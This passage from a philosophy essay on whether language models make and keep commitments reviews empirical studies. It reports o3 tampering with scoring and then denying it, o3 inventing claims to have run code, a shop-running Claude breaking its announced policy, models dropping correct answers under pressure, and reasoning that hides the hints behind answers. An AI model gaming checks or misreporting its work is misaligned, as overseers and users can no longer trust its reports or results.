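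This is a plausible account of a system that only converses, and it explains why such a system may defend a claim in one chat and attack it in another. It is less plausible for a system that checks the time in Lisbon and then moves an appointment in Nadia's calendar. We could predict the new appointment from what the system takes the time to be, and asking which reply it thinks suitable would not improve the prediction. By Dennett's standard, then, giving a model tools may give it beliefs about more things, if it uses the tools consistently.

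### Keeping a conversation straight

Avoiding contradiction is only a small part of being consistent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that anyone who claims that Paris is the capital of France is also committed to the claims that France is a sovereign country and that Paris is a city in France. It proposes using such commitments to measure a model's "epistemic stability". A model could do badly on this measure without ever asserting both a sentence and its negation.

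Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) tested something close to Brandom's updating. They spread the instructions for tasks such as writing a program or solving a mathematical problem over several messages. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the models got all the instructions at once. The models tended to guess the missing details early, write a full solution, and rely on it too much when later messages showed the guess was wrong.

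The models could do many of these tasks when they had all the information in one message, so much of their difficulty was in revising. This supports Brandom's view that updating is especially demanding. It doesn't support the stronger claim that no algorithm can do it, because the models updated correctly in many conversations. The models in this experiment and the ones below date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

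### Taking a claim back

Nadia was right to withdraw her claim because the message gave her a good reason. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) tested how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro respond to objections, using questions about mathematics and medicine. They objected to both right and wrong answers, sometimes with a bare denial and sometimes with a citation. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of cases, going from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. Objections with citations were the most likely to make a model abandon a right answer.

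A player of Brandom's game should retract a claim only for good reasons. A model that also retracts for bad ones is treating the objection itself as a reason, or is following a learned habit of agreeing with users. This is good evidence for Sambrotta's view that retraction on request can be a simulation, but it isn't decisive, since an impressive citation can also mislead a person who is capable of commitment.

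Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found a tendency in the other direction. Their models answered two-option questions, then got advice from another model, along with a figure for how accurate that adviser was. The models changed their answers less often when they could see their first answer than when it was hidden. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Seeing their first answer therefore affected what the models did next, which a defender might call a crude way of keeping a commitment. But entitlement to an answer should depend on the evidence, which was the same whether or not the first answer was visible.

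Yuqing Yang and Robin Jia (2025) studied mistakes that a model should be able to catch by itself. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York might name Hillary Clinton, yet answer "Chicago" when asked in a separate conversation where she was born. The models could retract such answers but seldom did. Yang and Jia used internal patterns that earlier researchers had linked to whether a model treats a statement as true. When the pattern for a wrong answer corresponded to "true", the model usually did not retract it. When Yang and Jia shifted the pattern towards "false", the model retracted more often.

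This result favours those who attribute beliefs to models, because a state that seems to register whether a claim is true also affects whether the model withdraws it. Sambrotta could reply that the state only changes which words are likely to come next, but Nadia's change of mind did that too, so this is no reason to deny that the state is a belief. The more serious worry is that such probes sometimes detect something that merely accompanies truth.

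In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated its reply as a set of commitments. He then pressed it to use more morally loaded terms, and told it to suppose that a study had contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing a claim. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools within our space of reasons and not yet clearly participants in it. One exchange can't establish much about models in general, but it would be worth testing on a larger scale whether models will say "I was wrong about that" or only explain how a view might change.

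### Doing what it said it would do

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The system could search the web, send messages, set prices and keep notes. It offered a discount to Anthropic employees, and one of them pointed out that employees made up nearly all of its customers. The system agreed and announced that it would stop giving discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It also told staff it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

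By Brandom's standard, the announcement about discounts was a commitment to act, and the system neither kept it nor withdrew it. Lack of memory does not fully explain this, since the system had a tool for taking notes. The promise to make deliveries was worse, because the system had no body and could not keep it. One month in one shop is an anecdote, but this kind of evidence bears most directly on commitment, because the system had time to keep its word and customers who could hold it to its promises. The episode also makes it harder to claim that the system believed the discounts were a bad idea. Someone who attributed that belief to it would have correctly expected the announcement, but would also have expected the system to act on it the following week, which it did not.

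METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the scoring. In one case the researchers asked it ten times whether it had done what the user intended, and it answered no every time. People who cheat at cards also know the rules and break them, and we still say that the rules applied to them. This counts against the view, which Sambrotta might hold, that a system which recites a norm and then ignores it is not bound by it. Knowing that the cheating was wrong is some evidence that o3 grasps the norm, but that knowledge does not seem to have any tendency to stop the cheating.

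### Reporting its own states

Sellars thought that people learn to report their thoughts because others train them, as Jones trained Dick. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples of risky choices that never described the choices as risky. When they asked the model about itself, it described itself as inclined to take risks. It had not been given examples of such descriptions, so in one respect it did better than Dick, who needed Jones's applause to learn.

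Models' reports about particular episodes of reasoning are less accurate. Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Texas patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also studied how it adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions for two models that write out their reasoning. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In these cases, the models gave reasons other than the ones that produced their answers, which makes it hard for anyone to challenge the reasoning they actually used.

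Tool-using systems can also misreport what they have done. In 2025, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, tested an early version of o3 without giving it any tool for running code. It often claimed to have run code anyway, and when questioned, it defended the claim with further inventions, such as having used a laptop outside the chat. This is almost the reverse of what Brandom requires, since a challenged speaker should either show her entitlement to the claim or give it up.

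Lindsey (2025) checked some of the self-reports models give against internal states he had created. He found the pattern of internal activity for a concept, added it to a model's activity, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the pattern and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice one when he had added nothing. In another experiment, he put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. But if he had also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier activity, it was more likely to say it had meant the word and to make up a reason.

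The experiment with "bread" bears on commitment because a speaker must be able to tell what she meant to say from words that merely came out. The model seems to have a limited ability to do this, and to use its earlier inner states when it does. Fenoglio accepts that models can report some of their states, but denies that such a report is a commitment until the system belongs to a practice where others can challenge it. He is right that a reliable report need not be a claim, as a fuel gauge shows. But unlike a fuel gauge, the model can disown or defend a word in its reply when someone asks about it, and its answer sometimes depends on what it had been about to say.
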